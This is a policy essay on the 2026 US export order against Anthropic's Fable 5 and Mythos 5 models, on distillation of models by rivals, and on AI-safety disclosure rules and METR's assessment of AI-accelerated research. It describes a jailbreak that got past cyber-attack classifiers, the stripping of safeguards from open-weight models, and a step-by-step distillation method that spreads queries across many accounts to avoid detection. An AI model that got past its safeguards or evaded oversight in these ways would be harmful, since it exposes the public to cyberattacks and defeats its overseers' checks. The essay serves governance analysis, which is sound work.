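The chip rules affect who can train a powerful model more than who can use one. Anyone with an account can send questions to a model on an American company's servers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to restrict this kind of use by telling Anthropic to get an export licence before letting any foreign person use its two most capable models. Anthropic then switched both off worldwide. The department was apparently worried that users could get round one model's safeguards. That is a safety problem, but no federal safety law gave officials the power to stop a release.

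### The orders of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that relied on cooperation with developers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design classified tests of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

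According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. In the signed order, Trump ruled out using its section on model releases to create a mandatory licence, but officials kept their existing powers under other laws, including export control law.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with strong safeguards, including automated classifiers that block requests that look useful for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

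Anthropic received the government's order on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that a named export now needs a licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and it does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

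Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", as well as their and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the requirement, he withdrew it for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

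Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It promised to:

- give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release
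- investigate significant "jailbreaks", meaning ways of bypassing a model's safeguards, and report them to the government quickly
- provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing
- work with the government and other developers towards a shared voluntary standard

Some of what Anthropic promised continued earlier cooperation, and much of it resembles the voluntary framework of 2 June. But Anthropic made these promises at the end of a dispute in which the government had taken the company's best products off the market, and other developers would have noticed. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request.

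### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A Commerce Department regulation lets officials require a licence for a particular export if they see an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

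The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation names particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

Both grounds also require an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server and only the answer reaches Canada. BIS had advised that using software over a network, like renting computing power, is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies relied on this advice, which was still on the bureau's website in June. Mayer Brown adds that the pending Remote Access Security Act suggests BIS did not already have power over remote access.

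For foreigners inside the United States, the department had to rely on the deemed export rule, which applies to the "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question counts as a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or code. BIS said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to a technology is not a release.

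Giving a foreign employee a model's weights probably counts as an export, so the order had its strongest legal basis when it locked out Anthropic's foreign engineers who handled the weights. Some of them may have been the best placed to repair the safeguards, and they had to wait two weeks for an exemption.

The department could have answered that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a transfer. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the rule on deemed exports still excludes object code. Treating distillation more strictly without changing the rule would be odd.

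Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested a more promising theory, under which an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. A working attack program might qualify, because the control list covers technology for developing some kinds of intrusion software. This theory fits the danger better than the letter did, but it would apply only to certain answers. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that they would help someone make.

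The Treasury Department's sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. Officials have used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred them from using it against "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export control statute (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). That statute exempts decisions made under it from the general law on challenging federal agencies in court, so Legion had to show that the order fell outside the statute or broke some other law.

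Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). No judge ruled on the order, so the department could try the same approach again. The department's later November chip rule was more cautious because it controls shipments, which are clearly exports.

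### How dangerous was the weakness?

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He told members that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, carried out such assessments (S&P Global (2026)).

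The government's case was stronger than Kessler suggested. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. An official who learned that someone had bypassed them but did not yet know to what extent had good reason to act quickly.

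Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow:

- Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration.
- Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once.
- No developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. If one narrow bypass justified a recall, hardly any developer could release a new model.
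- Officials had at first given the company only verbal evidence.

Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a great deal of money at stake. It reports that the government's testers called both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but this is the company's summary of their opinion. Lutnick's order contained no technical findings to compare with Anthropic's account.

The dispute's outcome gives some support to Anthropic's account. The government lifted the controls after the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Officials who believed the safeguards were fundamentally unsound would probably have wanted more than a fix for one technique. But officials may have cared more about the promise of early access to future models.

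Much of the disagreement arose because nobody had defined how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure if other models can do the same work. A scale written by developers needs outside checking, but officials could adopt and enforce a version of it.

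### Compared with a safety licence

Nuclear Regulatory Commission licences are a useful comparison because they also cover a technology that can harm the public and help foreign adversaries.

| | Export order to Anthropic | Nuclear safety licence |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | No published test for restricting a model or restoring access | Published regulations |
| Evidence | Verbal at first, by Anthropic's account | The company's safety file and the regulator's written review, with secrets removed |
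| Notice | None; the order took effect at once | The company applies before it starts work |
| Appeal | Private talks; a customer's lawsuit ended without a ruling | Hearings, then the courts |
| Misuse at home | Outside the order's terms | Covered by rules on safety, guards and theft |

Six days after the order, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked about most of these points in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what standard the department had applied, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology for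 control. Kessler acknowledged in July that other agencies had not conducted a review, and said that an is-informed letter did not require one.

The lack of criteria also left Anthropic's treatment open to suspicion. The company was fighting the Defense Department over its supply-chain designation at the time, and Just Security notes speculation that the government had singled it out. There is no direct evidence that the dispute influenced Lutnick, but a published standard applied to every developer would have made such influence much easier to rule out.

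The best argument for using a letter is speed, because a full licensing review can take years and a dangerous model could do its damage in days. But safety regulators can also act quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to shut down immediately, provided it gives its reasons. The operator can demand a hearing and ask the commission to suspend the order in the meantime if the order appears to rest on mere suspicion. Congress could give an AI regulator the same emergency power.

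Domestic misuse is the more serious gap. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, yet the order would have let Anthropic keep offering an unrepaired Fable 5 to every US citizen. The public was protected from domestic misuse for 18 days only because the company could not tell citizens from foreigners. With a better identity check, it could have complied fully and still left hundreds of millions of people able to exploit the weakness. The repair came out of the negotiations and was not required by the order's reported terms.

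The shutdown also harmed safety, because organisations were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Axios reports that losing the model weakened allied countries' cyber defences. The exemptions of 26 June restored Mythos 5 only to certain American organisations, though Anthropic said it was still working to extend access to foreign partners.

### US rules on model releases since July

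Just Security predicted in June that the Commerce Department might have no choice but to send more private letters unless the government was willing to consider wider safety rules for AI. At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models, and he cited the executive order of 2 June as the current framework. He also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

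Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. This makes the process much less voluntary, because a developer that declines to share its model risks a letter issued without published criteria and may agree to almost anything officials ask. The arrangement could work well while officials ask for sensible tests, but it offers little protection if they make other demands or stop asking for tests.

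The Bureau of Industry and Security's November chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), did not create a standing process for models. It also removed the Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights, from which developers could at least tell in advance which models needed a licence.

On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 30 June it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. The company would benefit from binding its competitors to the same rules, but the June order also gives the public a reason to want them. Without such rules, officials have to either rely on a developer's cooperation or apply a law about foreigners more broadly than it was intended.

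### Why published weights escape

Export law was able to stop Fable 5 because Anthropic kept the weights and could switch the model off. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot switch it off, because anyone may already have a copy. Anyone who runs the model privately can also remove its safeguards without the developer finding out.

The law also treats published models more leniently. US export rules exempt published technology and software, and the Diffusion Rule's entry for weights excluded models whose weights were public, as *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out. A company may therefore face an export order if it puts its model behind classifiers and monitors its customers, but be exempt if it publishes the same model's weights. The exemption makes sense for ordinary scientific papers, but for a model that could help with mass harm, it favours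 the kind of release that nobody can undo.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish, but argues that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". Chips are the obvious candidate, but restricting them is less useful for controlling a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Governments could also intervene before publication, while the developer still has the only copy. An order at that stage could prevent a dangerous release altogether, but in the United States it might be an unconstitutional restraint on speech.

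Lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly work as instructions to a machine. An essay in the legal publication Lawfare argues instead that language models are a form of "pure speech" because developers build them from human expression. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but that restricting their open release would still be a prior restraint. Rozenshtein's distinction seems sound for the weights themselves, since no person can read them, but a court might also consider the researchers who need weights to study a model.

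Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, although he thinks it unclear whether weights are speech. American courts have long required such protections when officials license speech. In a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must, within a short fixed time, either approve the film or go to court, where the censor bears the burden of proof. The court must also rule promptly. Neither the encryption rules in Bernstein's case nor the order to Anthropic included these safeguards.

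Applied to model weights, these requirements would let officials hold back a release briefly while a judge considered the evidence. A mistaken delay would set a developer back some weeks, but a mistaken publication could not be undone. The judge would need technical help and would often have to hear secret evidence. Still, designing a licence this way would add little burden, and even if weights turn out not to be speech, it would provide the deadlines, evidence and appeal that were missing in June.

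None of this would bind a developer in China, and American officials have considered other measures against Chinese open models. Tech Policy Press reports that some suggested export controls in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. Sanctions could stop American companies from hosting a Chinese model, but they could not remove copies people had already downloaded. They also would not cover an American open model with the same abilities. Tech Policy Press argues that addressing the risks of such a model would require giving its developer a duty to reduce them before release.

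### China's draft export catalogue

China has started writing export rules for AI models in a more conventional way, by listing technologies and asking for comments. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited section and 26 to the restricted section, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

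Of these 40 technologies, 23 concern AI. They include:

- using AI to generate and alter malicious code
- using AI to discover software vulnerabilities
- core technologies of large language models
- AI agents and computing clusters
- the design of AI chips

*China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (DIGITIMES, 2026) indicates that the controls target the strongest models, so most AI technology would remain free to export. The draft would also ban exports of technologies for genetically modifying pathogens and for enhancing their traits by passing them repeatedly through hosts or cultures, the general method of Fouchier's ferret experiments.

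The commerce ministry says the revision is routine management of the technology trade and is not directed at any country. The list suggests mixed motives. Controls on malicious code and enhanced pathogens could reduce the risk of mass harm, but 12 of the 40 technologies are for making solar panels, an industry where China has a commercial lead to protect.

The Chinese ministry reached the opposite conclusion from Lutnick on remote access. A foreign customer may use a Chinese model through an app, a website or a programming interface, because the technology stays with the company. Installing the model on a customer's own servers abroad may need permission, though a Chinese company that runs it abroad on its own cloud could qualify for easier treatment. This distinction is much closer to the traditional meaning of an export, and a company can tell in advance which category it falls into.

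The draft also offers weaker protection against misuse. A foreign hacker needs a model's answers, which the draft does not control, rather than the company's training methods. The draft also excludes technologies that are already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and new exports involving open-source AI could qualify for automatic licences. It would therefore do more to keep foreign competitors from acquiring Chinese know-how than to keep dangerous abilities from foreign users.

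The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies from the day the draft appeared until the revised catalogue takes effect. The requirement covers sales of technology to foreign buyers, licences for use abroad and changes in who controls the technology, including deals already under way. This gives the ministries a record of who is exporting what before they decide what to forbid. The Commerce Department had no comparable record when it wrote to Anthropic, although the voluntary framework of 2 June could eventually provide one.

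## Trade secrets in AI: copying by rivals and disclosure to regulators

China's draft export rules treat a model's technology as staying with its owner when foreigners only send the model questions. American developers are less confident of this, because a rival that collects enough answers can train its own model on them. Secrecy about how a model works can slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but it can also keep regulators and outside scientists from seeing a danger inside the company.

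### How distillation works

Distillation trains one AI model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. To copy from a rival's model, a developer goes through roughly these steps:

1. It builds a capable model of its own, since a weak student learns little.
2. It writes a large number of prompts covering the skills it wants, such as repairing software.
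3. It sends them to the teacher from many accounts, so that no single account stands out, and records the answers and any visible reasoning.
4. It throws out bad answers. With programming tasks, it can run the code to see whether it works.
5. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain.

Suppose the teacher answers a prompt x with the word fragments y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

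L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability the student assigns to each fragment, given the prompt and the fragments before it. The loss is low when the student is likely to produce the teacher's answer. The copier does not need the teacher's weights, code or training data.

### Why ownership law gives little protection

A developer could patent its training methods, but it would have to publish them, and a rival that trains a copy on the model's answers may not use those methods. US law lets a patent owner block imports of goods made abroad by a patented process. An appeals court ruled in 2003 that this law covers physical goods, not information, so it probably would not block imports of a model copied this way.

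Copyright is no better suited. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, and developers' terms usually give customers any rights in the model's answers. The student model does not contain a copy of the teacher model's weights, and copyright may not protect those weights anyway. Developers are also in an awkward position, because many defend their own training on other people's books and articles as fair use.

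Trade secret law clearly covers the theft of a model's weights. It covers copying through the model's answers less clearly, because the developer sends those answers to customers, and federal law lets a buyer study a product to find out how it works. The developer's best reply is that creating thousands of false accounts to collect answers is not ordinary study. In a 2020 case about insurance quotes, an appeals court held that using a bot to copy a database on a huge scale could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer would still have to link particular answers to the abilities of a competitor's model, which is difficult.

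Contract law best fits the training of a rival model on a developer's outputs, since leading developers' terms forbid it. But Henderson and Lemley question whether such terms can be enforced, and the account holder who agreed to them may be a reseller or an invented person. Even if the developer wins, it has to collect damages from a company in another country.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had held 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese developers. The average was under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately. At about the same time, OpenAI told a House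 committee that people at DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions.

US officials began making such accusations too that summer, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection.

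In September, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China's government had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers had already denied deliberately training their R1 model on OpenAI's outputs, but said the web pages they used might have contained some.

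The number of exchanges measures how much text a rival collected, but not how much its model improved. If each answer in the February case ran to 2,000 word fragments, the total would be about 32 billion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 450 times as many. A small amount of excellent material can still matter a lot late in training, when a developer is teaching a model to reason or use tools.

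People in Washington disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from copying. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, finds that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. Fedasiuk thinks distillation explains less of it, citing DeepSeek's advances in reinforcement learning and Moonshot's work on teams of AI agents. He expects a crackdown to slow Chinese progress but not stop it. His view fits the technical process better, because a developer must already be good at training models to make much use of stolen answers.

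### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

American officials and developers also argue that copying is dangerous because the copy acquires the original model's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible. Some of a commercial model's safeguards are outside the model, such as classifiers that block requests and staff who watch for suspicious accounts, and nobody can copy those from the model's answers. The copier also has no use for refusals and will probably discard them with the other bad answers.

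Evidence that distillation weakens safeguards is limited. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The gap is large, but it could exist because DeepSeek did less safety training of its own. To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the copied answers.

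Publishing the weights is a clearer problem. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Anyone could strip out the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing power, and the danger would be the same even if Zhipu had copied nothing.

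### The theft bill, the Entity List and training data

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would use export control law against companies that extract abilities from American models. The secretary of state would identify the organisations involved, and a committee of officials from several departments would vote on whether to put them on the Entity List (Hansen, 2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*).

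The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill, which will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Officials can list a company without the bill, but Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that they had not listed anyone over distillation by October.

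何 sets out the main criticisms of the bill. The bill relies heavily on breaches of a developer's terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could widen the grounds for a federal penalty by rewriting its terms. The bill would also create a public list of offenders without requiring enough evidence from anyone but the complaining companies. Critics want it to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, to require a public summary of the evidence in each case, and to protect safety research. Fedasiuk would also punish industrial-scale fraud rather than the technique itself. This is the better rule, because a safety researcher who collects thousands of answers under a real name does none of the harm the bill is meant to prevent.

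Listing a company might not achieve much. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it released the model that worried the committee. Answering questions over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export, and Hansen concedes that a listed company could keep opening new accounts. She supports the bill mainly because a wider lead would give American companies time for safety testing, but the procedure she describes would not require them to use the time that way. A separate, more modest bipartisan bill would have the government's standards agency help developers defend themselves (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

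Chinese developers can also buy some of what they might otherwise copy. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that American firms sell specialised training data to Chinese laboratories, and argues that officials could stop the sales under existing law. Export control is the most likely route. Data prepared privately for one customer is not published, so the exemption for published information would not apply, and the Commerce Department could send the seller an is-informed letter. The department would first have to show that the data counts as controlled technology, which is uncertain for a collection of programming exercises. In November the House committees' findings still listed these sales as a continuing problem.

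Stopping the sales would be the easiest of these measures to enforce, because the sellers are in the United States and keep invoices. But it could push the work to data firms in other countries.

Developers have meanwhile changed their products. Zhou describes an Anthropic feature that makes a model's reasoning harder to extract by preventing users from altering the record of a conversation. Such measures can also hinder outside scientists studying why a model behaved badly. Developers can avoid this problem by giving researchers private access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their best internal models and the models' unedited reasoning.

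### What developers must disclose by law

Three laws require developers of the most capable models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. The table shows the New York law as the legislature amended it in 2026. An EU amendment that year postponed many rules on high-risk AI systems but left the duties below in place.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
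| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments | Much the same | A summary of the training data. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice also publish summaries of safety documents where this helps to reduce risk |
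| Must give only to officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | Similar summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours | Technical documents on request; serious incidents. Signatories also submit their full safety framework and model reports |
| May withhold as trade secrets | Details in published documents | Details in published documents | Details in public summaries and in information for business customers, but not generally from the European Commission |

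In California, a company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must keep the unredacted version for five years. No official has to approve the redaction beforehand, so a mistaken or self-serving one may go unnoticed unless the attorney general investigates. The summaries sent to the state's emergency services office are exempt from public records requests.

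European officials can see much more, because they can demand documents, test a model themselves and appoint independent experts to help. The Act requires them to protect trade secrets, including source code. Their powers are weaker over a model that a company uses only internally, because most of the Act's duties apply only to models placed on the EU market. California's law covers internal use but requires only a summary, so neither system guarantees officials a full account of what an unreleased model is doing inside the company that built it.

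### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An unreleased model can be dangerous if it helps to build its successor faster than people can check the result. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR examine how much its models were helping to build their successors. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

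METR neither tried the unreleased models nor asked to. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which progress had sped up 1.9 times. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speedup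 and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors speed up. The redactions covered measures of intermediate progress, estimates of improvement in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached a conclusion.

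Readers can still examine the index and argue about its weaknesses, but they cannot check why METR gives AI most of the credit. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the project or see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that the reasons for this finding are missing from the redacted version. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws the worrying conclusion that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that would test it.

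These gaps matter because Anthropic's safety policy depends on the missing information. As Cotra explains, the company reaches a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and AI is plausibly the cause. The published index gives some evidence about the rate, but most of the evidence about the cause is secret. Cotra thought Anthropic had already reached the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had reached the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

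The company's August risk report shows how a redacted account can mislead without containing a false statement. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added, according to Brinsa, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". One of its figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. The public learned of the difference three months later, and only because an outsider had read both versions.

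Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. Describing which methods speed up AI research would help every competitor, including careless ones, to use them, and could bring forward the danger METR was measuring. METR did not endorse this reasoning. The secrecy also protects a commercial lead worth billions of dollars, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

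### Ways to check what a company keeps secret

Confidential filing lets officials see evidence that the company withholds from rivals. It is the nearest equivalent to a nuclear plant's safety file, and the EU already uses it for models on its market. California could learn much more from these filings by asking for the underlying assessment and not just a summary. But officials need enough expertise to understand the material and enough security to protect it. Mowshowitz proposes that Congress subpoena the full METR report, which would give the evidence to people with the power to act, but a congressional committee may not be able to protect algorithmic secrets.

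Outside assessors can supply the expertise. In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. The arrangement resembles managed access at a chemical plant, but no treaty requires it, so Anthropic can narrow or end the access. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

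Giving secrets to an assessor also creates another target for thieves. Attackers stole a key for public AI models from METR in March 2026, and in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses. Governments already vet people for access to nuclear secrets and could do the same for AI assessors. A legal right of access would help even more, because an assessor could then criticise a company without risking exclusion from future assessments.

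Whistleblowers can reveal what a company chose not to disclose. California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical risks if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. This protection excludes most of the engineers who build the models. A 2016 federal law gives wider immunity, covering anyone who discloses a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer alarmed by how fast a lawful project is advancing may therefore have no violation to report. The amended New York law has no whistleblower section of its own.

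An assessor can also certify the company's public summary, so that readers learn whether the evidence they cannot see matters. METR's practice has varied. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, it stated that, except where noted, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. In March METR (2026) read an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by a model and reviewed the redactions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers a report from February, METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence. The November assessment includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss, which is more useful than an assurance alone.

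Certification requires readers to trust the assessor's judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that publishing the evidence lets companies learn safety methods from one another, brings in scientists who do not profit from going faster, and allows outsiders to judge the assessors. Without published evidence, a company could hire a friendly assessor and few people would notice. But the first benefit is hard to separate from the harm Anthropic fears, because a rival could use the same evidence to make its models safer or faster.

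The four methods work best together. Officials should receive the full evidence in confidence. An assessor they approve should certify the public version and state whether each important redaction protects the public or only the company's competitive lead. Whistleblower protection then lets employees report evidence the company withheld from officials. Redactions could also expire after a fixed time unless the company justified them again, much as a defence agency has to renew a secrecy order. AI methods become outdated quickly, so a year-old estimate of algorithmic progress might give a rival little help but still let scientists check whether METR had been right.
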